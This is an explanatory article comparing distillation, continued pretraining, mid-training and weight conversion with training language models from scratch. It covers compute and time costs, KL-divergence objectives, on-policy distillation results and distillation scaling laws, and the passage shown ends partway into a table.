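# Distillation, continued pretraining and mid-training as alternatives to training a model from scratch

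## What does training from scratch take, and what does each shortcut keep?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set by training. To train a model from scratch, a developer starts with random weights and trains them on trillions of words for weeks or months, using hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs).

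The alternative to training from scratch is to start from a model that already exists. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. Continued pretraining resumes the original kind of training on a finished model, with new data. Mid-training uses selected data after general pretraining and before the tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Weight conversion changes a trained model's architecture, size or tokenizer, then uses further training to recover lost performance. These methods usually cost far less than training from scratch, but they don't all preserve the same things from the existing model, and some improvements may require a new model trained from scratch.

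### A fresh run from start to finish

Training from scratch begins with preparing text. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, Meta collected web pages, removed duplicates and poor documents, and settled on a mix of roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's tokenizer has 128,000 entries and averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2, so the same number of tokens covers about a quarter more English text. The developer has to choose the tokenizer before training starts because the network has a separate list of weights for each entry (16,384 numbers in this model).

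Next comes initialisation, which just fills the network with random numbers. Training then runs the model over a batch of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. The yardstick is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the right token:

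L = −(1/D) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here D is the number of tokens, and a lower loss is better. A randomly initialized network spreads its probability roughly evenly over the vocabulary, so with 128,000 entries the loss begins near ln 128,000, or about 11.8. The model learns all its grammar and facts through training that reduces this loss.

The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update, follows a schedule. In Meta's schedule, the rate rose for 8,000 updates (the warm-up) and then fell along a cosine curve, reaching a hundredth of its peak after 1.2 million updates (the decay). Large steps speed up early progress, and smaller steps later let the weights settle. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not destroy the run. Most of the shortcuts start from a checkpoint.

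The training data change late in the run. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best case to follow because the institute published its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens of general data, then mid-training it on 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, question answering, instructions and worked reasoning. Another 100 billion tokens, rich in long documents, raised the length of text the model can handle from 8,192 tokens to about 65,000.

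Mid-training keeps the pretraining objective of predicting the next token, but the size of the stage varies widely. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that mid-training took 5–10% of the training operations for the previous Olmo generation, with the learning rate falling to zero. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists 5 trillion tokens for the corresponding stage of Alibaba's Qwen3, nearly as much as Olmo 3's entire general pretraining. Meta's report gives the length of Llama's final learning-rate decay as 40 million tokens, which would be under three updates at 16 million tokens per update. Mo and colleagues' table gives 40 billion, which is more plausible.

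The result is the base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers apply post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights according to the reward each attempt earns. Many developers, including Meta and the Olmo team, also train on pairs of better and worse answers.

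### Counting the compute, and the days

Developers measure compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on the model's numbers. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the standard rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model from scratch takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per weight to process it, then about four more operations per weight to work out how to adjust the weights. For Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's figure.

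Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so N counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total. Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters, but by the same rule, training it on 36 trillion tokens took more compute than training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The rule leaves out part of the compute for attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. That part grows with the square of the text's length, which is why Meta left long documents until late in the run.

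Training time equals the compute, C, divided by the product of the number of GPUs and the speed each one achieves. Meta reached 400 trillion operations a second per GPU on 16,384 GPUs, so the run would take 67 days without a pause. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for the model, or 78 days on that many GPUs. Meta used *up to* 16,384 GPUs, so the real run may have lasted longer.

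| Model | Compute for pretraining | GPUs | GPU-hours | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | up to 16,384 | 30.8 million | about 78 days (calculated) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,048 | 2.8 million | about 57 days (calculated) |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4,096 | about 6 million | about 61 days (calculated) |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 512, then 1,024 | up to 1.4 million | 56 days (published) |

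The Apertus figures come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments that tabulates the cost of published models. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts that model's training cost at $5.576 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. This much-quoted figure excludes earlier research and trial runs.

Olmo 3 has the most useful timetable, because Ettinger and colleagues counted elapsed days. General pretraining took 44.5 days, mid-training 1.5, the long-document stage about one, and post-training nine. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 56 days cost $2.75 million. The team measured 1,960 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens need about 780,000 GPU-hours, but the run used roughly 977,000. Crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble therefore seem to have taken about a fifth of the machine time.

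Post-training used to take a tiny share of the compute, accounting for only 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, but it has since grown. Reinforcement learning (RL) for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, took three weeks on 512 GPUs, and the Olmo team later ran RL for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1.

### Compute, calendar time, and trouble

Compared with training from scratch, a shortcut can save compute, calendar time, or the labour and risk of launching a large run. A method that saves a lot of one may save little of another, though people often treat them as a single saving.

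Continued pretraining and mid-training can save much more compute than time, because smaller jobs tend to run on fewer GPUs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that adapting a 70-billion-parameter Llama to Southeast Asian languages, by continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, took about 76,000 GPU-hours. Training Apertus, a model of the same size, from scratch took about 6 million, roughly 80 times as much. But the adaptation ran on 64 GPUs of one kind and 128 of another, which works out to three weeks if the two groups ran at the same time, or four if they took turns. Apertus took 61 days, only two to three times as long. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an open model trained for about €500,000, shows the same pattern within a single project. Mid-training used about 5% of the GPU-hours but lasted seven days on 64 GPUs, while the main pretraining phase lasted 23 days on up to 512.

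Even on a fixed cluster, halving the compute for general pretraining does not halve the length of the project, because the later stages take just as long. If the Olmo team had needed half the pretraining compute, that stage would have taken about 22 days instead of 44.5, and the whole project 34 days instead of 56, a 40% cut. The later stages, from mid-training to RL, would still have taken about eleven and a half days, roughly five of them for the final RL runs. That time includes work other than training. In the SFT stage, the team trained with four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about another 12 evaluating and merging the results.

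A developer also can't make up the time simply by adding chips. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so updates have to happen in sequence, and extra GPUs help only by splitting each batch into smaller pieces. When Meta doubled its GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384 at the same batch size, the speed of each GPU fell from 430 to 400 trillion operations a second, so the whole cluster became 1.86 times faster instead of twice as fast. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of operating large training runs, cites a larger drop for Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. Throughput (evidently per GPU) fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second as its developers went from 16 machines to 60, and they had to retune the system to restore it.

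The same developers also found that some software did not yet support their new chips, and a data-loading fault stretched start-up to more than eight hours. Still, hardware failure looks manageable for a team with good automation. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of Llama training, most of them from faulty hardware, but only three needed serious manual work. DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll V3 back to an earlier checkpoint.

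The bigger risk of training from scratch is probably having to commit to an architecture and tokenizer for the whole run. Finding out which choices work costs more than the run itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. This is thin evidence, because the estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, and they measure money rather than operations. If they are roughly right, a shortcut that only makes the final run cheaper leaves most of the research compute spending in place. A shortcut that reuses a proven design may also spare its developer many of the experiments.

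### The slow loop

Some improvements reach users only after a developer has trained a new base model. In this cycle, the slow loop, the developer finds an improvement, builds it into the next training run from scratch, and waits for that run and the post-training to finish.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) kept Olmo 3's training recipe almost unchanged, altered the architecture, and trained a new 7-billion-parameter model from random weights. The new model reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 7B with 35% fewer tokens, but the existing Olmo 3 7B did not improve. After mid-training, the team also tried removing the part of the network that encodes each token's position, then continued training on 100 billion tokens of long documents. This small weight conversion shows that a design change doesn't always require training from scratch.

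A development cycle that includes training a model from scratch can't be shorter than the training run, and runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates a ceiling of around nine months, beyond which a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. Its median date for reaching that ceiling is May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers' release histories are the place to look for how often they actually start a new run.

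### What each technique keeps

The techniques differ most in what they carry over. Distillation can train a student without copying any of the teacher's weights. The student can start from random weights, which still requires a training run from scratch, or from a trained model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the second approach. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then merged their skills into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teachers score each token.

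Continued pretraining and mid-training are harder to tell apart, since both train existing weights on new text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by continuity. Mid-training inherits the learning rate from the run it belongs to and deliberately keeps some general data, while continued pretraining may do neither and so risks erasing old abilities. In practice, careful developers also add replay, a share of the old training data, to continued pretraining, which makes the distinction less clear.

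| Technique | Keeps from the old model | Changes | Needs as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The teacher's behaviour, as far as the student can reproduce it | The student's weights; its size and architecture can differ from the teacher's | A teacher or a stock of its outputs, prompts or other text, and a student |
| Continued pretraining | Architecture and tokenizer, with the finished weights as a starting point | Knowledge and skills that the new data cover; older ones may fade | A base-model checkpoint, new data, usually some replay, and a new learning-rate schedule |
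| Mid-training | Architecture (mostly), tokenizer, weights and the learning rate of the run in progress | The balance of skills, often towards mathematics, code and long documents | A checkpoint from late in pretraining and billions to trillions of selected tokens |
| Weight conversion | As many of the trained weights as still fit the new design | Architecture, size or tokenizer | The weights themselves, a rule for mapping them onto the new design, and data for repair training |

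## How does distillation transfer abilities from one model to another?

Suppose a text reads "She poured the coffee into the". The teacher gives *cup* a probability of 0.7, *mug* 0.2 and *glass* 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Distillation adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, across millions or billions of positions in text. Developers can train the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities, on text the teacher generated, or on the teacher's scores for text the student generated.

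### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the first method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). For language models, the teacher and student process the same text, and each assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary at every position. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. In ordinary pretraining, the student would learn only that the next word here was *cup*. The teacher's probabilities also show that *mug* was a reasonable choice and *glass* a possible one, which the student would otherwise have to learn from many similar sentences.

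A well-trained teacher often puts nearly all its probability on one token, so the rest of the list hardly affects training. Hinton and his co-authors got around this with a setting called temperature. A model first computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each token, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At the normal temperature, T = 1, a confident teacher might give three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. At T = 2, the same scores give 0.84, 0.10 and 0.06. The order stays the same, but the less likely tokens now have enough probability for the student to learn from them. Both models use the raised temperature during training, and the student goes back to T = 1 afterwards.

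This method needs the most access to the teacher, because the developer must have its complete output at every position, which in practice usually means having its weights. The two models also need the same vocabulary so that their lists of probabilities line up. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and two bytes per number, the probabilities for a billion tokens would fill about 256 terabytes, so developers tend to recompute them when needed or store only the highest few at each position.

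### Two ways to measure the gap

The usual measure of the gap between two lists of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Swapping P and Q changes the answer, so there are two versions. Forward KL puts the teacher first, and reverse KL puts the student first. For the coffee example:

Forward: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats

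Reverse: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.1682 + 0.1216 + 0.1386 ≈ 0.092 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The two numbers are close here because the two models roughly agree. They differ more when the student can't match the teacher and has to compromise.

A teacher might give three possible continuations probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. One student gives them 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, while another gives each a third. Forward KL is 1.24 for the first student and 0.32 for the second, so minimising it favours the student that spreads its probability evenly. Minimising reverse KL favours the student that concentrates on one continuation, because its reverse KL is 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the other.

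Forward and reverse KL penalise different mistakes because they weight the logarithm for each token differently. Forward KL uses the teacher's probability as the weight, so it heavily penalises a student for giving low probability to something the teacher often writes. Reverse KL uses the student's own probability, which penalises the student for writing things the teacher almost never would. A small student trained on forward KL spreads its probability across everything the teacher might write and ends up giving some to nonsense. With reverse KL, it tends to concentrate on one of the teacher's good options and drop the others, which researchers call mode-seeking.

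### Training on text the teacher wrote

In the second and simplest method, a developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to predict the answers token by token, as in supervised fine-tuning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to a 2016 paper by Kim and Rush.

The student is trained only on the tokens the teacher chose, but on average its target is the same as before. Its expected loss on the teacher's text equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the teacher's text is), and the entropy doesn't depend on the student. The text is a noisier signal because the student isn't given the probability 0.7 directly, but is trained on examples in which *cup* appears in about seven of every ten such sentences.

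A developer needs only the teacher's text, so this works even with a model behind a paid service. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), for example, distils reasoning from two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, by asking for brief solutions and then for expansions of them. The method uses only the solutions that the teachers show to any user, not their weights, logits or hidden reasoning.

The weakness, which researchers call exposure bias, appears when the student has to write on its own. It learned to predict tokens that followed a capable teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. Once it makes an error that the teacher never makes, it's in a situation that its training never covered, so it's more likely to make another, and the errors accumulate.

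The longer a response is, the more likely the student is to stray from what the teacher would usually write. If the chance were one in a thousand at each token, the student would stray at least once in 63% of 1,000-token responses and in more than 99% of 5,000-token ones. Reasoning models often write even longer responses. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a model-training service, cites earlier evidence that students trained this way can copy a teacher's confident style without its accuracy.

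### Scoring the student's own text

On-policy distillation removes the mismatch by letting the student write. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and returns the probability it would have given to each token.
3. The training program gives each token a reward, the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.
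4. An update makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely.

In the coffee example, the student's reward is ln(0.7/0.5) = +0.34 for writing *cup*, −0.41 for *mug* and −0.69 for *glass*. It writes these words with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its average reward is −0.092. This is the reverse KL from before with the sign flipped, so raising the average reward lowers the reverse KL by the same amount.

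The teacher processes an existing response in a single pass, which is much faster than generating a response token by token. It must return probabilities for text that the developer supplies, so a service that returns only text isn't enough. Any model with published weights will work if it shares the student's tokenizer.

| Form | Who writes the text | What the student learns from at each token | Access to the teacher |
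|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Anyone, since existing documents will do | The teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Weights, or a service that returns the full list |
| Training on teacher text | The teacher | The one token the teacher chose | Text only |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probability for the token the student chose, or more of the list | Probabilities for text the developer supplies |

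RL also trains the student on its own attempts, but gives it much less feedback. A pass-or-fail reward at the end of an attempt carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt is. When the student fails, it learns that its answer was wrong but not where it went wrong. On-policy distillation scores every token, so the amount of information grows with the length of the response.

Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the scores with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave the worst scores to tokens that began the phrases where the reasoning went wrong. It did not penalise the final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it. An RL reward based on the answer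 would have penalised every token in the response equally.

In a direct test of the difference, described in the same post, Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics problems, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up with its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, while RL had taken 70. Distillation also used smaller batches and shorter responses, and the company puts the total saving in compute at 50 to 100 times. That figure excludes the RL run that produced the teacher, which has to be done before distillation can start. The company's explanation is that RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, while distillation copies the strategy without repeating the search.

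### What the cost figures leave out

The most-quoted comparison of on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning (RL) comes from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team started with an 8-billion-parameter model it had already trained on teacher text, then trained it further with each method separately. RL raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth as many.

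Qwen's own report gives the tenfold saving in compute, and distillation also did better on every other benchmark in the table. But this is one comparison on one model, and the table leaves the compute used for the shared starting checkpoint blank. It gives a single total for each method, which isn't split between student and teacher and doesn't include the teacher's training.

The team also points out that distillation improved pass@64, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 64 tries, while RL didn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so distillation's rise from 90.0% to 93.3% is one extra problem.

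Thinking Machines Lab tried to repeat the result. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from QwQ-32B, another Alibaba reasoning model, which raised the score on AIME 2024 to 60%. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. This is below Qwen's 74.4%, but it supports the claim that the final improvement takes little compute. The company estimates that reaching 70% by training only on teacher text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute.

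That range depends on whether the teacher's answers already exist. The on-policy stage used 8.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the student and 8.4 × 10¹⁹ for the teacher, about 1.7 × 10²⁰ in total. Going from 400,000 to 2 million prompts of teacher text would take 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the student, nine times as much as the on-policy stage, if someone else has already published the answers. If the teacher has to write them, that adds 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and raises the ratio to about thirty. The post also gives a ratio of 18 in GPU-hours, which leaves out the teacher's scoring.

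The company estimated the 2-million-prompt result by extending a trend line, without running that version, and took the RL figure in its comparison from Qwen's report. It used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because that model worked slightly better, but calculated compute as if the teacher had 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the base model used as the student. The experiment is therefore better evidence about restoring known abilities to a base model than about moving them from a large model to a small one.

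The bigger omission is the compute used for the first 400,000 prompts. Training the student on them took 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP and generating the teacher's answers took 8.5 × 10²⁰, together about seven times as much as the on-policy stage. If you count both routes from the base model instead of from the 60% checkpoint, the saving drops from 9–30 times to roughly 3–4 times, which is still large.

*Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) reports the lowest compute use, 30 GPU-hours to reach 69.9% on AIME 2024. Before the on-policy stage begins, the student writes one response to each prompt and the teacher scores them all once. Training then reuses the stored scores. Standard on-policy distillation keeps the teacher running throughout, because the student writes new text after every update. With the same student and teacher, it took 120 GPU-hours and reached 68.5%. The shortcut seems to work because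 the student changes little during this stage, so its old responses still resemble what it would write now.

Of the 30 hours, 10 went to the student's writing, 4 to the teacher's scoring and 16 to training. The process started from a model that already scored 63.7% after supervised fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3-32B. Wu and colleagues call the 30 hours the full pipeline, but their breakdown omits this fine-tuning. Their settings for it were 3,000 updates, each on 128 sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, which comes to at most 6.3 billion tokens, or 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the speed Meta's GPUs reached on Llama 3.1, that would take about 210 GPU-hours, seven times the reported 30, not counting the time the teacher took to write the answers.

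| Source | Starting point on AIME 2024 | Result | Cost of the on-policy stage | Compared with | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | 55.0%, after training on teacher text | 74.4% | 1,800 GPU-hours | RL: 67.6% for 17,920 GPU-hours | Starting checkpoint, teacher's training |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 60%, after 400,000 prompts of teacher text | 70% | 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | More teacher text: about 70% (extrapolated) for 9–30 times the compute | First 400,000 prompts, teacher's training |
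| Wu and colleagues | 63.7%, after fine-tuning on teacher text | 69.9% | 30 GPU-hours | Standard on-policy distillation: 68.5% for 120 GPU-hours | Fine-tuning, teacher's answers for it, teacher's training |

The compute figures for these three experiments leave out the training of the teacher, so they don't show whether distillation still saves compute when someone has to train a teacher for the purpose. They also leave out the training of the student's base model. By the 6ND rule, pretraining Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as Thinking Machines Lab's on-policy stage. The experiments add reasoning to a model that already gained its language and general knowledge through training from scratch.

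Once a good teacher exists, generating the student's text takes up more of each training update than running the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that an ordinary update took 868 seconds on two GPUs with one 4-billion-parameter teacher. Replacing that teacher with three models, one of them twice its size, raised the time to only 1,043 seconds, most of which was still spent generating the student's text.

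### Merging specialists into one model

*DeepSeek-V4* uses on-policy distillation for a different purpose, to merge specialist models into one. DeepSeek trained its previous model, V3.2, in a single RL stage on a mixture of tasks, including mathematics, programming and using tools. But training on one kind of task can make a model worse at another, so for V4 DeepSeek replaced the mixed stage entirely with merging.

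DeepSeek trains each specialist from the same base model, first fine-tuning it on examples from one area and then applying RL with rewards designed for that area. It also trains separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, from quick answers to very long deliberation, by varying how strongly the reward discourages length. This produces more than ten teachers.

A single student then writes responses to prompts from all the areas, and training minimises a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences:

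L = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

Each teacher has a weight wᵢ that reflects its importance. DeepSeek wants the student to follow the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems and the coding specialist on code. It says that averaging the specialists' parameters directly, though simpler, often damages performance, as mixed RL does.

DeepSeek compares the student's and teachers' probabilities across the whole vocabulary, while most earlier work used only the token that the student wrote. The single-token version takes less compute, but its rewards vary widely from sample to sample, and DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable. In a much smaller test by Li and colleagues, with one teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, the single-token version did about as well as comparing the 16 or 64 most likely tokens. Perhaps the extra precision matters only with many teachers or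 very long responses, but neither study tests that.

Handling full probabilities from ten teachers, some of which may have trillions of parameters, takes some engineering. DeepSeek keeps the teachers' weights in shared storage and loads them when needed. It stores each teacher's final hidden state, a much shorter list of numbers from which the model computes the probabilities in its last step, and repeats that step during training. For a model with Llama 3.1 405B's dimensions, this would mean storing 16,384 numbers per token instead of 128,000. DeepSeek also sorts the training examples by teacher, so it has to load the weights for each teacher's last step only once per batch.

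This arrangement probably saves calendar time, because separate teams can train specialists in parallel and improve one without rebalancing the others. DeepSeek says its system substantially speeds up releases, but it reports no GPU-hours for the merging stage and no side-by-side test against mixed RL on the same base model. The finished model's scores show that merging can work at 1.6 trillion parameters, but not how much better it was than the stage it replaced or how much compute it saved.

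### When on-policy distillation fails

A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee a better student. Li and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, compared distillation runs that worked with runs that failed. Their main examples use two small reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The 1.5-billion model did not improve at all when the 7-billion model was its teacher. When the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a copy of the student that had gone through further reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and its teacher, even though JustRL-1.5B was slightly worse at mathematics than the 7-billion model.

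Then the researchers reversed the roles and made JustRL-1.5B the student. With its own earlier version as the teacher, it lost everything that RL had given it. With the 7-billion model as the teacher, it fell to almost the same level, even though this teacher scored higher than the student did. On-policy distillation pulls the student towards the teacher's habits, and whether those habits are better plays no part in the calculation. (The same goes for habits that nobody wanted to pass on.)

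Li and colleagues draw two conditions from this. The first is that the student and teacher should already reason in similar ways. They measure this by comparing each model's 16 most likely tokens at a given point and calculating the share that appear on both lists. This overlap rose from about 72% to 91% in a successful run but barely moved in failing runs. Of two 4-billion-parameter teachers with similar scores, the one with more initial overlap gave better results with the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model.

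The second condition is that the teacher must have something new to offer. The 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models were trained on the same data with the same recipe, so the larger one mostly just fit that data better. When the researchers used a version of the 7-billion-parameter model with additional RL as the teacher, the student improved substantially. The condition fits the evidence well. But while a developer can measure overlap in a few minutes, they can't check beforehand whether a teacher has "something new", because the researchers apply that label after seeing which runs worked.

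DeepSeek's specialists look like good teachers on both counts. They share a base model with the student, so they should reason similarly, and each has gained something from its own RL.

The researchers offer two remedies for poor overlap. One is a cold start, which means first training the student on text from the teacher. They fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter base model on 200,000 responses from its teacher, then applied on-policy distillation. This model stayed ahead of one trained without the cold start, but it also had far more training, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, the result helps explain why all three cost experiments started from a model that had already learned from teacher text.

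The other remedy is to use prompts from the teacher's post-training. Rewording the same mathematics problems to match the instructions that the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, had seen was enough to improve the student's scores on all three benchmarks. Using the same problems the teacher was trained on also helped, but it made the student's responses much less varied, so the researchers suggest mixing in other prompts. Neither remedy helps if the teacher has no new abilities to pass on to the student.

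Wu and colleagues recommend using the same model to write the text for the cold start and to do the scoring. When they used Qwen3-32B for the text and QwQ-32B for the scores, standard on-policy distillation reached 64.8% instead of 68.5%, and their precomputed version lost 6.8 points. Thinking Machines Lab didn't follow this rule in its replication, which might be one reason it fell short of Qwen's result. Following the rule also means generating the fine-tuning data again when switching to a new teacher.

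The teacher also can score only what the student writes, so its scores can never favour a fact the student never produces. Thinking Machines Lab ran into this limit when it built an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. Qwen3-8B answered 18% of questions about the documents correctly and scored 85% on a test of following instructions. Training on documents alone raised its score on the document questions to 43% but lowered its instruction-following score to 45%.

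Training on a mix of 70% documents and 30% chat gave scores of 36% and 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, using ordinary chat prompts, then raised them to 41% and 83%. The new knowledge came from training on documents, and distillation restored almost all of the lost behaviour.

The teacher's scores also become less reliable as the student's response gets longer, because the text drifts further from anything the teacher would have written. Li and colleagues tested this by having the teacher take over the student's solutions partway through. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its continuations were 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's, but this advantage shrank to 2 points when it took over after 16,000 tokens.

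Training shows the same pattern. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens per response worked best, and at 10,000 and 15,000 the runs became unstable late in training. At 15,000, the instability started near the end of the responses and spread backwards. Wu and colleagues also found no benefit from going beyond 4,096 tokens. Li and colleagues tested only mathematics, on students of at most 7 billion parameters, so the best limit may differ for larger models. DeepSeek has built its system to run on-policy distillation on sequences of up to a million tokens, but its description covers memory and data handling, not whether a teacher's scores are still useful that far into a response.

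## When does distillation save compute, and can it produce a model better than its teacher?

The compute figures for on-policy distillation leave out the cost of training the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) includes it. The team, at Apple, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, then fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its training data and the quality of its teacher. Instead of normal pretraining, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities on ordinary web text, so the results apply to making a new base model, not to adding reasoning to an existing one.

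### A formula for the student's loss

Developers use formulas called scaling laws to predict a model's loss before they train it. For ordinary training, the Apple team uses this one:

L₀ = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as before. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The researchers estimate the constants from many training runs. Adding parameters or tokens shrinks the term in brackets, but each further addition shrinks it by less.

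For a student, the formula starts from the teacher's loss, Lₜ, and adds a penalty for imperfect imitation:

Lₛ = Lₜ + G × (a/Nₛ^α′ + b/Dₛ^β′)^γ′

G = Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

Here L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the other symbols are positive constants. A larger student with more data imitates the teacher better, which shrinks the bracket. G grows as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

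The formula doesn't include the teacher's size or training data. The team varied the teacher's parameter count and number of training tokens while holding its training compute fixed, and found that the student's loss depended only on the teacher's final loss. A small teacher trained on more tokens is therefore as good as a large one with the same loss, and it takes less compute to run. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses, even for models stronger than those used to fit it.

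### Who pays for the teacher

Whether distillation saves compute depends on how much of the teacher's cost you count. In simplified form, the total is:

C ≈ 6NₛDₛ + u × 2NₜDₛ + v × 6NₜDₜ

The terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher over the student's text, and to train the teacher. Each of u and v is 1 if the corresponding teacher term is counted and 0 if it is not.

This example uses two model sizes from the paper, a teacher with 7.75 billion parameters and a student with 1.82 billion. At about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb also used in the paper, the teacher trains on 155 billion tokens and the student on 36 billion. Training the student takes 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, running the teacher on the student's tokens takes 5.6 × 10²⁰, and training the teacher takes 7.2 × 10²¹. The last column of the table shows how many tokens the student could train on without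 distillation, using the same compute.

| Teacher costs counted | When this applies | Total compute | Tokens for ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
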